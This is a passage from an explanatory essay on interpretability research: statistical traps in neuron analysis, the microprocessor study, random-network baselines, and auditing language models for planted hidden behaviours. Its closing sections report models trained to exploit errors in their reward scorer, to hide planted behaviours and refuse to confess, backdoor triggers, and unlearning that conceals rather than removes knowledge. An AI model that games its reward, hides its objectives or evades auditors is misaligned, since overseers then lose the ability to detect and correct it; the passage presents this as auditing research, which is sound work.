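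The only complete success involved a network that plays the game Breakout, whose weights Astra had written without training. Goworek and colleagues asked two AI agents to translate this network into an ordinary computer program without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested. But only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, and its units worked like on/off switches. In a trained network, nearly every weight is nonzero and the computation is spread among them.

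Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that Astra probably has these abilities only because its training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. Consistent with this, Takehi and colleagues' post reports that Astra analysed small language models using a method from Elhage and colleagues that nobody had mentioned to it. Astra also succeeded on networks it could not have seen before, so it can apply known methods to new cases. Barez questions whether it can go beyond those methods, and none of these experiments shows that it can.

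### AI agents as researchers

An AI that reliably applied existing methods would be valuable even without new ones, because there are far more neurons and features than people can inspect. AI agents already do a good deal of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of the company's research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

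Agents do worse when nobody can specify in advance what a good answer looks like. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the agents' versions. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day, often after tests on poor or artificial data. When their own reviews turned up problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the budget for calling AI models unspent.

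Failing to reconsider is a particular problem in interpretability, where a first explanation is often plausible but wrong. "Cats and cars" matched the images that most strongly activated unit 4e:55, and Cammarata proposed the V shape only years later. An agent that stops at the first description that fits will produce many wrong labels.

### Trusting the interpreter

An AI interpreter can find joint patterns that no person would have listed, as the Russian replies show. But the verbalizer is a language model about as large as the one it describes, so recording its neurons would leave researchers with the same problem. They can't tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, or whether the verbalizer added a conclusion that the activation doesn't support. A probe or sparse autoencoder is less able to add conclusions, because it computes little more than weighted sums. But the verbalizer's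 greater flexibility may also let it read codes such as XOR, which a linear probe can't.

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so the two may share blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a hidden trigger cannot put that trigger into words. But they also point out that training rewards the verbalizer for conveying what is in the activation, so it may report accurately even when the original model would lie if asked.

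Researchers don't have to trust an interpreter if they can check its findings another way. They found the faulty training data behind the Russian replies, and they could compare the Breakout programs with the network move by move. A statement that the model suspects a test is harder to check, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. The Anthropic team made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, which should reduce any suspicion, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11. This result supports using the measurements to compare tests, but it doesn't show that any single description is true.

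Checking a description's statements can expose false ones, but it can't show what the description leaves out. A natural language autoencoder with an FVE of 0.8 misses 20% of the variance, and the J-space accounts for at most 10%, so a description could omit everything in the J-space and still score 0.8. The actual descriptions do mention J-space concepts, including the planned rabbit, but a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that they mention the most important ones.

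## How can a real pattern be told from an artefact?

A program that tests enough candidate patterns on a recording will find one that fits by chance. Suppose a researcher has labelled 20 texts as true or false, and each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons is on or off at random in each text. The chance that a given neuron matches all 20 labels is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, so probably none will. But the neurons form about 47 billion pairs. If the program also checks whether exactly one neuron of a pair is on (the XOR rule), about 45,000 pairs should match every label by chance.

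To tell these accidental pairs from a pair that the network really uses, a researcher needs to test them on new texts. Each accidental pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the labels of 20 new texts, so probably none of the 45,000 would match all 20. This works only if the new texts play no part in the search. If the researcher adjusts the search after each failure and tests on the same texts again, those texts have become part of the search.

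### Correcting for many tests

Most real relationships are imperfect, so researchers use a statistical test that gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if the neuron and the property were unrelated. By convention, researchers often accept a result when p is below 0.05. If they test all 307,200 neurons and none is related to the property, they can expect 0.05 × 307,200 = 15,360 false hits.

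Suppose 1% of the neurons are related to the property and the test detects 80% of those. The list would then contain about 2,458 true hits and 15,206 false ones, so 86% of the hits would still be false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 307,200, or about 0.00000016, which keeps the chance of even one false hit to at most 5%. The stricter threshold also makes researchers miss weaker relationships. With 10,000 independent tokens, a neuron passes the uncorrected test if its activation has a correlation of about 0.02 with the property. After the correction, the correlation must be about 0.05, and detecting a correlation of 0.02 would take about seven times as many tokens. Testing all 47 billion pairs of neurons raises the required correlation only to about 0.07, because the required correlation grows far more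 slowly than the number of tests.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure misses fewer true relationships but lets in some false ones. It limits the expected share of false hits in the final list, in this case to 5%. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k / (number of tests). The procedure accepts everything up to the last rank that passes. With ten neurons, the first five ranks might look like this:

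| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

If the other five p-values are above 0.05, the uncorrected test accepts five neurons, Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four and Bonferroni accepts one. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain ways. Tests on neurons that share a residual stream may not meet this condition. A version of the procedure that allows any kind of dependence is about 13 times stricter for 307,200 tests.

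A permutation test accounts for dependence between neurons by repeating the whole search with shuffled labels. If the best neuron scores 0.3 with the real labels, but the best score also reaches 0.3 in 200 of 1,000 shuffles, the result is unremarkable. The test requires 1,000 extra searches but no extra recording.

The researcher should shuffle labels by whole document rather than by token, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. Suppose each neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, 0.81 between tokens two apart, and so on, and the property's values do too. A test that treats the tokens as independent would then wrongly link about half of all unrelated neurons to the property, instead of 5%.

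These corrections protect only against chance. With ten billion independent tokens, a correlation of 0.00005 would pass even the Bonferroni test, and most neurons in a layer probably correlate at least that strongly with almost any property, since they share an input. Many patterns in a very large recording are therefore real but explain little. Repeating an experiment also protects only against chance. The reruns for the *Neuron Persona Library* showed that most of its clear personas were not due to chance, but they did not show that those neurons affect the model's identity in ordinary use.

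### A chip with every transistor recorded

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether standard analyses of a complete recording would recover a known explanation. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. Another team had removed the casing from real chips, photographed the circuits and worked out how 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

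Jonas and Kording simulated the chip for ten seconds as it started up each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed the recordings as neuroscientists would analyse brain recordings. They knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as a circuit that adds two numbers.

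They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,560 transistors, all three games failed. For 200, two games failed, and for 186, exactly one did. The rest made no difference. The 186 transistors help with simple operations, such as addition, that one game happened to need while starting up, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

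Next, Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly related to brightness, but none of the five they present is directly involved in setting it. They suspect the relationship arose because the chip does different things at different stages of the game.

They also measured correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent predicted their joint activity badly. Schneidman and colleagues had found the same combination in the retina. Since this combination also occurs in a chip, it can't reveal much about what a system computes. Averages over regions of the chip had rhythms similar to those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. They also tried to infer which regions influenced each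 other by testing whether one region's activity helped to predict another's. This method found some real connections and missed others.

The last analysis described the activity of all the transistors during *Space Invaders* as a sum of six components, which Jonas and Kording compared with 25 known signals inside the chip. Some components followed the clock that synchronises the chip, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct, and in a brain study they might have counted as discoveries, but they don't explain how the chip decodes an instruction or adds two numbers. Jonas and Kording had also chosen the number of components by hand, picking six because it gave the most readable ones. In a system without a known answer, the freedom to choose that number, together with 150 possible matches between six components and 25 signals,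 would make a misleading result more likely.

The methods might work better on a neural network than on the chip, because engineers designed the chip whereas training produces the network. Jonas and Kording answer a similar objection about brains by arguing that the chip should be the easier case, since it has few parts, one type of transistor and no random noise, and researchers can do any experiment on it. They see little reason to expect a method that fails on the chip to succeed on a brain.

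For language models, this reply is only partly convincing. The games are in the software, and the same transistors run all of them, so there is no reason to expect a transistor for *Donkey Kong*. A language model has no separate software. What it has learned about Colorado is in its weights, so it makes sense to look for a Colorado neuron. The chip study therefore doesn't show that the methods fail on neural networks, but it found selective damage, strong relationships with some property and components that match known signals without explaining how the chip works, so these results are not enough to establish an explanation.

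Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from experiments that isolate one computation, or from knowing in advance that a processor contains adders. Nanda and colleagues were able to study one computation in isolation when they worked out how small transformers add, because addition was all those networks did.

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Nobody has a correct explanation of a large language model to check results against, but researchers can apply their method to a network with random weights. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies of them. An AI model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test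 with marked words.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained network and its random copies overlapped. For the smallest models, the random copies scored worse relative to the trained networks. In a control, the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. Scores then fell nearly to the level of guessing, which shows that some sets of features fail the test.

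A random network can pass because it preserves information about its input. The word "small" starts with the same embedding each time, so its effects on later layers are similar each time and an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. Suppose the embeddings, x, are a sum of rare features with strengths z along the directions in a grid D. Random weights, W, then give:

W x = W (D z) = (W D) z

The same features remain, along new directions. The nonlinear steps complicate this explanation, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result it explains.

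Some of the descriptions suggest far more understanding than a random network could have. One feature responded to "Stark" in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but it was described as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority.

Another measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which measures how widely the activity is spread. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Some features in trained networks responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, as one would expect of features that represent abstract concepts.

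The result from Heap and colleagues means that a high average score doesn't prove that the features reflect what the model learned. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. Researchers can make such a score more informative by also reporting the score for a random copy of the model, much as Hewitt and Liang compared probes on real and random labels. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they cite an earlier study of chess-playing transformers that found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

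### Different texts, different meanings

Researchers can also misread a trained network if they use too narrow a collection of texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. In one collection, those sentences suggested that the neuron represents song titles, or perhaps their sentence structure. A second collection suggested another meaning, and a collection of books suggested a third.

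For example, a neuron's activation might be 3 for a song title, 2 for a date and 1 for a question. If a collection has many song titles, they will fill the list of the neuron's top examples. Without song titles, the neuron will seem to detect dates, and without dates either, it will seem to detect questions. Each list is accurate, but it depends on the collection as well as the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish directions that represent a concept across all texts from those that do so only within one collection.

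Held-out texts from the same collection will support the same wrong description. Researchers need to check other kinds of text and look at weaker activations too. Shone and Dunlap list this dependence on the collection as one reason researchers turned away from neurons, and respond by examining each neuron's output weights, which don't change with the text. But interpreting those weights with the J-lens also relies on averages over a set of texts, so some of the problem remains.

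### Accidental connections and rival circuits

Connections between features can also mislead. Researchers can estimate a connection's strength from the weights alone by measuring how much the direction one feature writes to overlaps with the direction a later feature reads from. If the residual stream stores more features than it has dimensions, some overlaps are accidental. Two sets of a million features have a trillion possible connections between them. For random directions in 1,600 dimensions, a typical overlap is 0.025, but the largest of a trillion would be about 0.18, so a search for the strongest connections could turn up many accidental ones.

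Turner, Wu and Batson call these accidents interference weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study such connections and scored each one by how much it changes the output and whether it helps or harms. These scores can identify connections that do nothing useful on ordinary text, but a dangerous link between Nanda's pointed objects and socks would also seem to do nothing until the two appeared together.

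A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched trained MLPs for circuits that perfectly reproduce the network's behaviour. They found many different ones, and each had several valid interpretations. Strict causal tests did not reduce these to a single explanation.

Both kinds of ambiguity can arise in simple cases. If neurons A and B always have the same activation, and either is enough to produce the output, a circuit with A and a circuit with B both work perfectly. A single circuit can also have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron is on when two earlier neurons are both on, and off otherwise. It computes "and" if "on" means true, but "or" if "off" means true, because it is off whenever at least one input is off. The activations are the same under both interpretations, so only evidence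 about what "on" means elsewhere in the network can settle which is right.

Any of the rival explanations will do for someone who only wants to predict the network's output on the inputs tested, since they all predict it correctly. The choice between them matters more to someone who wants to change the network, because if they removed neuron A, neuron B would still produce the same behaviour.

### Finding a behaviour planted on purpose

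Researchers can test pattern-finding methods against a known answer by training a language model to have a hidden behaviour and asking people or AI agents to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective, while the fourth could only talk to the model and failed. The successful teams could search the training data, so their advantage did not necessarily come from reading activations.

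*AuditBench* (2026) makes such tests larger and easier to repeat. It consists of 56 language models with planted behaviours, some obvious and some subtle, and the models were further trained not to confess to them. An AI agent investigates each model using different sets of tools, so researchers can compare how well it does with each set. The agent did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that use the model's internals sometimes helped, but less than the black-box tools did.

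Some tools worked well by themselves but did not make the agent more successful. False leads could be one reason. If a tool lists 100 suspicious features and only one is relevant, a researcher who knows the answer will recognise it, but the agent has to investigate all of them. A fair test should also include models with nothing planted, because an auditor who reports ten suspicions about every model will sometimes be right by chance.

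Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents (texts written for this purpose) were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. Models that were better trained not to confess were even harder to audit. The success rate on one set of models is therefore a poor guide to success on models that acquired their behaviour in another way.

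Shone and Dunlap make the internal search easier by comparing each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They tested this on models with backdoors (behaviours set off by a hidden trigger) and on models whose training on narrow material had changed their behaviour more widely. Neurons helped an auditor find the planted behaviours, and some of the methods work from the weights. Retraining largely reused functions that the neurons already had, so a description of a neuron in the original model can still be informative. The comparison needs a copy of the original, and it can't reveal a behaviour that the original already had.

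Researchers auditing a new commercial model have no known answer to check their findings against, so they have to confirm them in other ways. Anthropic did this when it traced Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies to faulty training data.

Tools that examine a model's internals can still be useful when its answers are misleading. Shone and Dunlap also studied models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models did worse on a test of that knowledge, but most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide it through mechanisms similar to backdoors rather than remove it. An auditor who relied on the test scores could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.
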